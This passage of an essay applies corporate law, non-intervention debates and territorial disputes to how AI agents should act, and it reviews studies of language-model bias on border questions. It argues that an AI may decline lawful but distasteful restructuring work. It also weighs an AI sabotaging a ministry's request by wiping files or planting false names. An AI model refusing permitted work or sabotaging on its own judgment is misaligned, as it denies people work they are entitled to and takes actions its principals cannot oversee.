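Holmstrom argues in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The molds belong to a company, not to the factory's managers or its shareholders, and the company can own things only because the law treats it as a person.

The leading English case on whether a company is separate from its owners is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and five of his children held one each. As part of the price, the company gave him £10,000 of secured debt. It failed after strikes and a slump, owing £7,733 to unsecured creditors. The liquidator tried to make Salomon pay them, and two courts agreed, the first because it saw the company as Salomon under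 another name. The House of Lords reversed them, holding that a properly registered company was "a different person altogether" from its shareholders, even if one of them held nearly all the shares. The ruling also let Salomon collect on his secured debt before the other creditors got anything.

Limited liability stops a company's creditors from claiming its shareholders' own property. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) gave the name "entity shielding" to the reverse protection, which stops the shareholders' personal creditors from claiming the company's property.

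Suppose that Ruth and Sam each own half of the pump supplier:

| | Assets | Debts | Who can claim the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Presses, stock and cash: $900,000 | $700,000 to a bank and a steel mill | The bank and the mill |
| Ruth | House: $300,000; half the shares: about $100,000 | $500,000 to a personal lender | Her lender |
| Sam | House: $300,000; half the shares: about $100,000 | None | Nobody |

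Ruth stops paying her lender, who can take her house and her shares but would still be owed $100,000. Without entity shielding, the lender might also seize the company's presses, worth $200,000. That would leave the company with just enough to pay the bank and the mill, and Sam's shares would be worthless because of a debt he had nothing to do with. The bank and the mill would probably lose money too, because the workshop would earn less without those presses.

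Suppose instead that Ruth pays her debts, but a bad year cuts the company's assets to $400,000. The bank and the mill together lose $300,000. Sam's house would cover that loss exactly, but limited liability prevents them from claiming it.

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that entity shielding matters more than limited liability, which is much better known. Ruth and Sam could get something close to limited liability by contract if the bank and the mill each agreed not to pursue them personally. To get entity shielding by contract, they would need the same kind of promise from everyone who might ever lend to either of them, and Sam could hardly check that Ruth had obtained it.

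Lawmakers can make this shield stronger or weaker. In many partnerships, a bankrupt partner's creditors can force the business to sell its assets. Ruth's lender can't do that, because taking half the shares gives it only half the votes. At the other extreme, the personal creditors of a charity's beneficiaries have no claim on the charity. A company therefore has something like a membrane, but lawmakers decide how much gets through it, as they decide how much access walkers have to Scottish land.

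Courts occasionally set aside the separation between a company and its owners. In a 1962 English case, a man who had agreed to sell his house changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The judge ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. Since 2013, English courts have largely confined this remedy to people who use a company to evade a duty they already have. American courts go somewhat further, and may hold owners liable if they have treated the company's money as their own and left the company too poor to pay its debts. An AI agent should normally keep an owner's assets separate from the company's, but it shouldn't help an owner use a company to evade an existing duty, for example by transferring a house he has already agreed to sell.

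### What a company is, and whether it can be wronged

Lawyers have had three main theories of what a registered company is. Fiction theorists regard the company as an imaginary person, a convenient name for dealings among real people. Aggregate theorists identify it with its members, usually the shareholders. Real-entity theorists, whose view dominated legal debate from about 1900 to 1930, think a company exists in its own right and is more than the people in it.

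Gindis finds the old theories in modern economics. He counts the idea that a firm is a nexus of contracts as a fiction theory, and the idea that it is a collection of assets as an aggregate theory. Against the first, he argues that a firm can exist even if its boundary is blurred. This seems right, since a mountain exists even though nobody can say exactly where it starts. Against the second, he argues that assets can't hold themselves together. He defends the real-entity theory, and thinks the law plays a large part in making a firm one thing.

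Early real-entity theorists compared corporations to organisms, much as Critch treats organizations as living systems. Later ones dropped the comparison and argued on other grounds that corporations are real.

The theories give different answers when the owners themselves want to take the company's money. Suppose Ruth and Sam tell an AI to pay for their vacations from the company's account while the company still owes the steel mill. If the company is just its shareholders, they are spending their own money, but if it is a separate person, as the House of Lords held, they are taking the company's money and the mill has reason to complain.

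The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a better argument than the comparison with organisms. In *Group Agency* (2011) they discuss a puzzle about voting that first came up in courts with several judges. Here is a version for a supplier with three directors, who have agreed to sell the company only if the price is fair and the factory would otherwise find another supplier:

| | Is the price fair? | Would the factory leave? | Sell? |
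|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for selling and a majority rejects the sale. To act consistently, the board has to let one set of votes override the other. If it votes on the two reasons and follows the result, the company will sell, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have judgments of its own, which nobody could work out only by asking what most members think about the same question.

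If a board votes on reasons, an AI that emailed the three directors to ask whether they wanted to sell would get the wrong answer about what the company would decide. An AI working for the factory could also win the sale without changing any director's mind, by persuading the board to vote on the reasons instead of the sale itself. Respecting a company therefore includes not interfering with how it makes decisions.

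It doesn't follow that the company has a claim to respect for its own sake. List and Pettit think groups can be agents and we can hold them responsible for what they do, but they should have only the rights that serve individual people. That limit seems right, because a pump company feels nothing when it goes bankrupt, while its staff, owners and customers may suffer a good deal. It also fits Dalrymple's view that persons come first.

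### When the harm gets out and the claims don't

Limited liability is harder to defend when the creditor never agreed to deal with the company. Suppose the supplier still has its $900,000, but its insurance has lapsed when its truck hits a cyclist, who wins $2 million in damages. If none of the creditors has security, they share the assets in proportion to what the company owes them. The claims come to $2.7 million, so the creditors get a third of what they are owed, and the cyclist receives about $667,000. Ruth and Sam keep their houses and all the profits they have taken out over the years, because the company's boundary stops the cyclist's claim from reaching them.

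Owners can exploit this. In the 1960s a New York taxi owner split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. In 1966 the state's highest court ruled that a company's small assets were not enough reason to hold him personally liable to a pedestrian injured by one of its cabs.

Economists reply that few people would buy shares without limited liability. Somebody with $50 in an oil company could lose their home after a spill, so they would have to keep an eye on the managers. Wealthy shareholders would have to worry about how wealthy the others were, because creditors would pursue the richest first. Nobody could safely spread their savings over hundreds of companies. As for the creditors, one of the judges in Salomon's case said that "no one need trust a limited liability company". A bank can check the accounts, demand security or charge more interest.

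That is a good answer to the bank, but the cyclist never chose to trust anyone. In a 1991 article, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay for such injuries in proportion to their shares. Ruth and Sam would each owe the cyclist about $667,000, while someone who held a millionth of an oil company's shares would owe only a millionth of what the company couldn't pay. This mostly answers the worry about small investors, but collecting from thousands of shareholders in many countries would be slow, and some would hide their money. Compulsory insurance with a high enough minimum is simpler.

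Under present law, an AI should not take Sam's house to pay the cyclist. It has much less reason to help another trucking firm put each truck in a separate company. This arrangement is often legal, but an AI may decline lawful work that mainly serves to leave injured people unpaid.

### Firms staffed and run by AI

Coase noted that an invention like the telephone can make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it reduces the cost of organizing work more than the cost of using the market. AI agents could reduce both. If a factory's agent can compare a thousand pump makers overnight and bargain with each, the factory has less reason to make its own pumps. But if agents can also supervise a thousand extra workers, the factory could take over its pump supplier and several others. We can't tell from theory alone which effect will be larger.

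Williamson's limit on the size of firms might weaken too. It depends on people being unable to trust a new owner's promise to leave an acquired supplier alone. An AI manager that provably kept such promises would remove part of the problem, but proving that it keeps them would be as hard as proving that an AI agent follows treaties.

Kolt describes a founder who, instead of hiring a team, has AI agents research the market, build a prototype and forecast revenue for investors. By Coase's test these agents look like staff because the founder directs them, although they can't sign an employment contract, since the law doesn't treat them as persons. But if the founder rents the underlying model, its developer can withdraw access and so, by Hart and Moore's test, has the owner's power to exclude. The founder may then depend on the developer as much as a factory depends on its only supplier of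 pumps, while believing that the whole operation is in-house.

An AI might also run the company itself. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow this. A person would set up a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the AI decides, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Critics doubt that courts would accept the arrangement, and many states require a company to wind up if it stays without members for long. If it worked, it would go further than Salomon's company, which still had human members. It would also let an AI control property even though no legislature had granted the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

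Such a company would have no shareholders for an aggregate theorist to point to. On List and Pettit's view, the company's rights would depend on what those rights did for people outside it, such as customers and lenders. But an AI that respected the property of every legal person would keep out of this company's accounts as strictly as it kept out of Ruth and Sam's.

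## When a state's border shields abuse of the people inside it

A state's border can protect officials who torture their own citizens, because the rule against intervention keeps foreign police and armies out. A prisoner belongs to a community with its own customs and politics, and both are inside the state. An AI told to respect the prisoner, the community and the state has no guidance when the state's officers are hurting her and nobody can reach her without crossing the border.

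### Persons first, or a people's common life

Individualists hold that outer boundaries, such as a state's border, matter only because of the people they protect. Beitz (1999) argues in *Political Theory and International Relations* that a state's right to run its own affairs depends on how just its institutions are. David Luban derives the rights of states from human rights, so on his view outsiders owe non-intervention only to legitimate states. Dalrymple's proposal has the same ordering, since it puts persons first and includes nations only tentatively.

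In *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, Tesón (2001) imagines a provincial government that is massacring an ethnic group and whose troops will fight anyone who interferes. Almost everybody would want the federal army to go in, even if that meant civil war. Many people would object if the same army crossed an international border to stop the same kind of massacre next door. Tesón doubts that a border, which is often the result of past aggression, can make that much difference.

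Michael Walzer defended a strong rule against intervention in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. Four critics, including Beitz and Luban, objected that it put the rights of states above those of persons. In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) replied that he was defending the community living within the state. Walzer argued that people have a right to live in a community with its own history and to work out its politics among themselves. They owe a tyrant nothing and may rebel, but they may also decide not to, because they expect to lose or still find the government tolerable. Foreigners who invade to free them take that decision away.

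Walzer argues that outsiders should presume that a government "fits" its people. He drops this presumption if a distinct people is already fighting for independence, or if the government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its subjects. He also lets a state intervene in a civil war to offset another state's intervention.

### Walzer and his critics

In Nicaragua, the Sandinistas lost a first campaign against the dictator Anastasio Somoza in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they looked for allies, who made them commit to a particular kind of regime. Luban thought outsiders should have rescued the Sandinistas from the first defeat. Walzer answered that a rescue would have cut short their bargaining with these allies and let the rescuer choose the new government.

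That argument is good for Nicaragua, where the opposition could still organize, but weaker where the secret police arrest anyone who holds a meeting. Luban, whom Tesón quotes, retorted that such a government fits its people "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face". *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (Beitz, 2009) finds the word "fit" ambiguous. Fit is sometimes what outsiders must presume, sometimes a standard that a government can fail, and sometimes a fact about governments that fail other standards. If it means only that nobody has overthrown the government, a government can ensure it with a competent secret police.

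Walzer also imagines a case without violence, in which Algeria has a repressive religious and military regime with deep roots in its culture. Sweden has a chemical that would turn every Algerian who drank it into a Swedish-style social democrat, with no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not put it in Algeria's water supply. Most readers will agree, but individualists can explain why just as well, since Sweden would be drugging millions of people without their consent, so the example doesn't show that a community has any claim beyond those of its members.

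It does resemble an AI swaying voters one at a time, which the coercion test would miss. The definition of intervention in McMahan's *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (1996) includes manipulation, so it suits a persuasive AI better.

McMahan accepts that self-determination matters but thinks Walzer applies it too broadly. He finds it absurd to describe a government's abuse of some of its citizens as a single self harming itself. He imagines two peoples, the Alphas and the Betas, who live mixed together and are at war for control of the whole country. The Alphas would make the Betas second-class citizens, while the Betas would leave the Alphas' culture alone. If both peoples should control their own lives as far as possible, respect for self-determination may favor helping the Betas. McMahan also objects that Walzer lets foreigners help a government put down an early rebellion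 but not help the rebels, even though the government already controls taxes and broadcasting.

McMahan argues from proportionality that outsiders should wait for something as bad as a massacre. A war kills many people, so it makes sense only if it prevents something worse. But an AI might intervene without bloodshed, as Neyman's night watchman could by destroying weapons without injuring anyone. If McMahan is right, the threshold for intervening should be much lower for such an AI than for an army. Walzer's view implies that it should be almost the same, because the AI would still be deciding the Algerians' politics for them.

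Walzer and Tesón also disagree about whose consent a rescuer needs. Walzer thinks rebels may invite foreign troops only if a clear majority visibly supports them, and that by then they no longer need the troops. Tesón replies that the majority may be taking part in the crime. If one ethnic group is exterminating another, he argues, a poll of the whole country is worthless, and only the victims may turn down a rescue. He thinks nobody else may refuse help for a person in a torture chamber by citing the community's interests. That seems right for the torture chamber, but invading armies also kill bystanders, who get no veto under Tesón's rule. Some victims might refuse too. McMahan quotes a character in a Graham Greene novel, an opponent of Haiti's dictator "Papa Doc" Duvalier, who might fight for him if American marines landed, because "at least he's Haitian".

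In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Tesón thinks many governments are illegitimate but that it would still be wrong to invade most of their countries. Walzer would allow a rescue from genocide. They disagree about cases in between, such as a government that tortures thousands of prisoners without massacring anyone, where Tesón would consider force and Walzer generally would not.

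Another of Walzer's arguments applies to any single power that enforces rights everywhere. Separate states give people somewhere to flee and let them see other ways to live. If a world authority became brutal, there would be no refuge from it. Designers of a global night watchman need to answer this argument even if they reject his others.

### What the law now allows

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that whether a matter is purely domestic depends on how international relations develop. Treaties have since narrowed what counts as domestic. Parties to the Genocide Convention of 1948 must prevent and punish genocide, and parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 must not torture people or arrest them arbitrarily. A government that has joined these treaties can't tell the other parties that abuse in its prisons is a purely domestic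 matter. Those parties may criticize it and sometimes sue it, but the treaties give them no right to invade.

A commission set up by Canada proposed the "responsibility to protect" in 2001, after the failure to stop the Rwandan genocide and the dispute over NATO's bombing in Kosovo. World leaders adopted a narrower version at a UN summit in 2005. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help, first by diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means.

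Force is possible only if those means are inadequate and the national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people. A rigged election or a closed newspaper is not enough. The Security Council must also approve each case, with at least nine of its fifteen members in favor and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The text gives no state, alliance or company a right to act on its own. The United Nations calls it a political commitment that rests on existing legal duties.

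Sovereignty has therefore become more conditional for some states than for others. The 2001 commission had wanted the permanent members not to use their vetoes in such cases unless their vital interests were at stake, but the leaders left that out. Governments still invoke the principle but do little to act on it. In July 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that responses to early warnings were often "too little, too late", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026) reports.

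### Rwanda, Kosovo and Libya

In about a hundred days from April 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers there when the killing began, but two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut them to 270. A 1998 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict concluded that 5,000 well-equipped troops, sent early, could have prevented much of the slaughter. But the political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in 2000 that an American intervention could have saved only 75,000 to 125,000 Tutsi, given the time it takes to recognize a genocide and fly in an army.

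Even Kuperman's lower figure is an enormous number of people. But respect for Rwanda's border was not the main obstacle to a rescue, since the peacekeepers were already inside it and Walzer's rule would have allowed one. In *The Politics of Rescue*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, Walzer complained that governments increasingly found it easy to decide against intervening.

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, without the UN Security Council's authorization, to stop Serbian forces from abusing Albanians in Kosovo. The bombs killed about 500 civilians. Serbian forces drove out some 850,000 Albanians during the campaign, and most came home within weeks of its end. Many of Kosovo's Serbs and Roma then fled. An independent commission called NATO's intervention illegal but legitimate. People still argue about whether the bombing set off the mass expulsion or Serbia had planned it anyway.

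Libya in 2011 is the clearest case of the council authorizing force to protect civilians, the purpose leaders had agreed on in 2005. It did so by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, when Muammar Gaddafi's army was closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO kept bombing until the rebels overthrew him. Kuperman estimated in 2013 that the intervention made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. He assumes that Gaddafi would have retaken Benghazi quickly and without a massacre, which nobody can check. Defenders of the intervention point to Syria, where the West did not stop the government's attacks early on and the war killed hundreds of thousands.

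Studies of many conflicts don't depend on a guess about how a single conflict might have gone otherwise. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) studied civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths in a month with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. Reed Wood, Kathman and Stephen Gent (2012) found that outside military support for rebels raised government killings of civilians by around 40%. Matthew Krain (2005), who studied genocides and mass political killings, found that interventions against the killers or for their victims reduced the killing, while impartial ones made no clear difference.

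These results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different missions. UN troops usually arrive with the government's consent, while a government that expects to lose to foreign-backed rebels may become more brutal. But in all three studies the interveners chose where to go, so intervention will look better than it is if they avoid the most dangerous wars, and worse if they go only where the killing is worst. Statistical controls remove part of this bias, and a randomized experiment is not feasible.

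Luban and Tesón think a rescue is justified only if it does more good than harm, so evidence that Libya was typical of such rescues should push them toward Walzer's rule in practice. Walzer's presumption would weaken if people rescued by foreigners usually came to see the new government as their own, or if tyrannies almost never fell from within. Death tolls would not settle whether Sweden may use the chemical in Walzer's example.

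### Minorities within minorities

The same conflict arises within a state when it protects a minority whose leaders mistreat some members. In the 1970s Julia Martinez sued the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, which denied membership to her children because their father was an outsider but accepted the children of men who had married outsiders. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that federal courts could not hear her claim. The pueblo's members voted to change the rule in 2012, which supports Walzer's faith in internal reform, but by then her children had been adults for decades.

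In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka supports rights that protect a minority from the majority, such as control over its land or language, but not rights that let the minority restrict its own members' liberties. But he thinks a state should rarely force a self-governing minority to become liberal. His exceptions, which include slavery, genocide and mass expulsion, resemble Walzer's. Susan Moller Okin replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that much of the control over women happens at home and doesn't appear in any official rule. Outsiders who consult the group's leaders will mostly hear from older men.

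Chandran Kukathas would leave even very illiberal groups alone, provided that their members may leave. This rule suits an AI quite well, since it could check whether members are physically prevented from leaving without judging their religion. But a girl whose family took her out of school at twelve and married her off at sixteen may have no money and know nobody outside the group. Okin argued that people like her, who most need to leave, are the least able to. Kukathas accepts that members can lose a great deal by leaving but denies that this makes them unfree.

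Shared property can make leaving even harder. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused expelled members of a Hutterite colony a share of its assets because everything belonged to the colony. After a lifetime of work, they had almost nothing. An AI that wanted members to have a real option to leave could at least answer one who privately asked about shelters, schools or her legal rights, even if the elders objected. She would still decide whether to leave.

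### A ministry looking for dissidents

Suppose an authoritarian government's interior ministry subscribes to a foreign company's AI service. The ministry uploads a year of phone locations and social media posts from a city of a million people, and asks the AI to name residents who oppose the president. Peaceful criticism of the president is a crime under local law.

An AI whose only rule was not to cross boundaries might give the ministry the list of dissidents. The ministry already has the phone records, so the AI would not have to break into anything, and human police would make the arrests. Its designers could count working out a person's hidden opinions as crossing a boundary. That would protect the dissidents, but without an exception it would also stop the AI from helping police identify a kidnapper from the same records.

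An AI that also refused to assist would decline to make the list or to write software that made it. Both sides of the philosophical debate can accept this. Individualists will approve because the refusal protects people. Walzer's presumption against foreigners overthrowing the government doesn't require them to work for it. A state's authority over its territory doesn't entitle it to a foreign company's help, so the refusal doesn't violate its sovereignty.

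An AI that policed boundaries would go further. It might warn the dissidents, wipe the ministry's files or fill the list with false names. False names would send the police to other people's doors, and wiping the files would be an attack on the state's systems. Even a warning is risky, because the AI would first have to draw up the list that the ministry wanted, and the ministry might then seize it. The list could also contain mostly the wrong people. If 1,000 of the city's million people are dissidents, and the AI recognizes 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag 900 dissidents and 9,990 other people.

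As with the farmers' disputed strip of land, policing takes more judgment than holding back, and its mistakes are harder to undo. If the AI refuses because it has misread the request, and the ministry is really looking for people who planted a bomb, the ministry can come back with evidence of the bombing. It can't easily recover files that the AI has destroyed.

If the company were local, the law might order it to comply, and an AI that put domestic law first would then make the list. Kolt and colleagues' fallback to international human rights is better here, because the 1966 covenant protects peaceful criticism. The AI should refuse the task without boycotting the country. If it stopped scheduling operations in the hospitals until the president resigned, it would be coercing a state over its choice of government, which the non-intervention rule forbids.

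The ministry may switch to another model or hire more informers. If ministries that lost one supplier went on to arrest just as many people, refusal would look much less useful, although the AI would still have a reason not to do the work itself. The case for sabotage would need evidence that AI systems can almost always tell real persecution from a misdescribed or staged case, and that fewer dissidents end up in prison when the AI sabotages the work than when it only refuses.

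## Disputed territory, laws that reach abroad and several legal orders in one place

The interior ministry's request involved one state and an undisputed border. In other cases, two states claim the same land, one state's law covers acts inside another, or two legal orders apply in the same place. An AI told to respect every boundary then has to choose which claim or law to respect.

### Title, effective control and recognition

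Title is the legal right to a territory. Effective control is actual power over it, with or without title. Recognition is other states' acceptance of a claim. One state usually has all three, but on the Bakassi peninsula in the Gulf of Guinea, Nigeria governed while Cameroon claimed title under a 1913 treaty between Britain and Germany. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that the treaty gave Cameroon title and that Nigeria's control couldn't override it. Nigeria withdrew its troops four years later.

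Long and peaceful control of a territory can create title to it if nobody has a better one. An arbitrator reasoned this way in 1928 when he awarded the island of Palmas to the Netherlands over the United States, which had based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island.

Conquest no longer gives a state legal title to territory. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, other states must not recognize a conquest or help to maintain it. But when the International Court of Justice advised states in 1971 not to recognize South Africa's illegal rule over Namibia, it made an exception for the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those records would hurt the people living there.

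An AI could draw the same line by rejecting titles to confiscated apartments issued by Russian officials in Crimea but accepting birth certificates issued by those officials. The duty binds states, so a developer would have to adopt it by choice unless sanctions law already required the same thing.

### Three policies for an AI

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and still governs it. The UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm that Crimea belongs to Ukraine. Taiwan has had its own government since 1949. The People's Republic of China claims the island but has never ruled it, and only about a dozen states formally recognize Taiwan's government.

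Spain left Western Sahara in 1976, and Morocco now controls most of it, while the Polisario Front fights for independence. A UN mission arrived in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and organize a referendum, which never took place. On October 30, 2026, the Security Council let the mission's mandate lapse. According to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), Russia vetoed an American draft that had 11 votes, and a Russian draft got only three.

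An AI could follow UN practice, follow effective control or report every claim:

| Policy | Crimea | Taiwan | Western Sahara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow UN practice | Ukraine's | Part of China | Unsettled, with a right to self-determination |
| Follow effective control | Russia's | Governed from Taipei | Mostly Morocco's |
| Report all claims | Russia and Ukraine | Taipei and Beijing | Morocco and the Polisario Front |

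UN practice gives a clear and defensible answer for Crimea but an unusable one for Taiwan. UN staff treat the island as a province of China, citing a 1971 resolution that gave China's seat to Beijing but doesn't mention Taiwan. An agent that followed this literally would ask Beijing for a permit to open a shop in Taipei, where Beijing has no officials.

UN bodies have taken different positions on Western Sahara. allAfrica's *Morocco Lauds End of 35-Year Minurso Mission in Sahara* (2026) reports that the vetoed American draft would have made Morocco's autonomy plan the basis for talks. Two weeks earlier, a General Assembly committee had adopted its annual resolution on the territory by 152 votes to 2. Daouda (2026), in *Why Morocco Is Confident Entering a New Diplomatic Phase*, an opinion piece in a Moroccan outlet, calls this a victory for Morocco because the text refers to an earlier Security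 Council resolution that favors the plan. But Secretary-General Guterres insists that the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the people's right to self-determination, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026).

Effective control is easier to check, and an AI that goes by it would send the shopkeeper to the right office in Taipei. But that AI would also have treated Crimea as Russian as soon as Russian troops had secured it.

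Reporting all claims suits a student who asks which country Crimea belongs to, as long as the answer also explains how Russia got there and how few states accept the result. Without that context, the answer would mislead her by making Russia's claim look equal to Ukraine's. Reporting all claims doesn't help a shipping agent that has to pay harbor fees in Western Sahara, because the agent must choose whom to pay.

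The best policy therefore depends on the task. When answering questions, an AI can say separately who has legal title to a territory, who controls it and which states recognize each claim. When acting, it can deal with whoever runs the local government office, unless they gained control through unlawful force and the AI's action would help make that control permanent. This policy works well for Crimea and Taiwan. People disagree about whether the exception applies to Western Sahara, because the UN General Assembly called Morocco's presence an occupation in 1979, but the United States has recognized Moroccan sovereignty since 2020.

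### Answers that change with the language

Language models have not followed any of these policies consistently. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a test built from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. It asks which claimant each of 251 territories belongs to, in English and in the claimants' own languages, for a total of 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages.

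GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, named the country in control 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages, a relative gap of about 22%. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut the gap to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34%.

When asked about Crimea, GPT-4 chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian. When told to act as a UN peacekeeper, it chose Ukraine in both languages. On the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967, GPT-4 chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic without that instruction, but with it switched to Syria in Arabic only. Telling GPT-4 to think like the UN is evidently not enough to make its answers consistently match the UN's position.

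A follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), found that giving a model documents to read could also change its answer. GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands to China when asked in Chinese, but to Vietnam once it was given English documents, although most of these were neutral.

The developer's country can affect a model's answers, as can the language of the question. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked five models about four East Asian disputes in four languages. On the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, a small Korean model backed Korea in 12 of 16 answers and Japan in one. But a small Chinese model was almost evenly split on the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which China and Japan both claim, so a model's origin doesn't reliably predict its answers.

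*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political questions. On disputes between countries with different languages, models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. On the Aegean islands, for instance, GPT-4o-mini favored Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Answers about Crimea were much more stable. Eight of the nine models said it was Ukraine's, and seven of those eight did so under every kind of prompt they received.

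In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all of them in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none. These results depend heavily on what counts as a right answer. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, required models to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a model that faithfully followed UN practice would fail. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but the paper's table gives different scores in the two languages for only 12. With only ten questions, just one of those differences was statistically significant.

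The newest study suggests that language affects how strongly current models lean more than which side they favour. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, four of them about Crimea, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was pro-Ukrainian in every language, including −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Sango has little written text, so its weaker score may be partly because the models understood the statements less well.

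Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda reaches the models through their training text but doesn't trace it to that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, does contain material of this kind, including Russian reports of 96–97% support for "reunification" in Crimea's 2014 referendum and Ukrainian reports of an "illegitimate annexation" under military pressure.

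All these studies tested answers, not actions. If agents' actions also vary with the user's language, two employees of one shipping company could get different customs forms for the same port because one writes in Arabic and the other in Spanish.

### Recording who recognizes whom

Some problems with disputed territory start in databases that allow only one owner per place. Wikidata, a public database, lists Loaita Cay in the Spratlys under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which used Wikidata to write test questions for models, dropped its question about the cay for this reason.

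In *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (March 2026), Limbaugh and Beverley propose a better format based on an ontology, which in computing is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. Ontologies let people combine databases without contradictions. A database that records Taiwan as both sovereign (according to Paraguay) and not sovereign (according to China) contradicts itself. Recording instead that Paraguay recognises Taiwan's sovereignty and China denies it avoids the contradiction, since nobody disputes that the two governments took those positions.

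Their proposal has two rules. A state is sovereign only if some state recognizes it as sovereign, and one state recognizes another only if it has publicly documented and declared this. The second rule would keep an AI from wrongly inferring from Denmark's and Latvia's votes that they recognize Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara. According to Observer (2026), in *Qué plantea el Frente POLISARIO ante Naciones Unidas en la nueva etapa*, on a pro-Sahrawi website, both countries voted for the American draft but stated that their votes did not recognize Moroccan sovereignty.

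The first rule is much weaker, because a state may recognize itself. The republic that Russian-backed separatists proclaimed in Donetsk in 2014 would satisfy it if it was a state, which is disputed. Limbaugh and Beverley say that some recognitions should weigh more than others, but they leave the weights for later work and let the user decide whether to record a state as sovereign. Their format would help an AI report claims accurately, but the AI would still need another way to decide which claim to act on.

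### When one state's law applies in another

Even where nobody disputes a border, laws cross it. International lawyers generally accept five grounds on which a state may apply its criminal law:

- **Territory.** The crime happens at least partly on its soil, as when someone fires a rifle across a border.
- **Nationality.** One of its citizens commits the crime abroad.
- **The victim's nationality.** Someone abroad attacks one of its citizens. States disagree about how far this ground extends.
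- **Protection.** The act threatens the state itself, like forging its currency.
- **Universality.** The crime is one that any state may punish, such as piracy.

These grounds overlap, so several states may claim the same case. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state may apply its law to events abroad unless a rule forbids it, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Treaties have since reversed the result for ship collisions, and many lawyers now think a state needs a positive ground to apply its law abroad.

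The *Lotus* distinction suits an AI fairly well. Foreign law may govern what an agent does, but that doesn't allow the agent to enforce it abroad, for example by freezing files on a server in another country.

The "effects doctrine" extends territorial jurisdiction further. In 1945 an American court held that US competition law could apply to agreements foreigners made abroad if the agreements were intended to affect American imports and did affect them. Under this doctrine, an AI that sets prices for sellers in a hundred countries could be subject to the competition law of each one.

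Courts sometimes decline to apply their own country's law to conduct abroad out of comity, meaning respect for other states' laws and interests. But in 1993 the US Supreme Court refused to do so for London insurers whose conduct was legal in Britain. British law didn't require that conduct, the court reasoned, so the insurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by following the stricter rule. An AI could settle many conflicts by doing the same. But if it always followed the stricter rule, one government's ban on jokes about its king could stop the AI from telling them anywhere.

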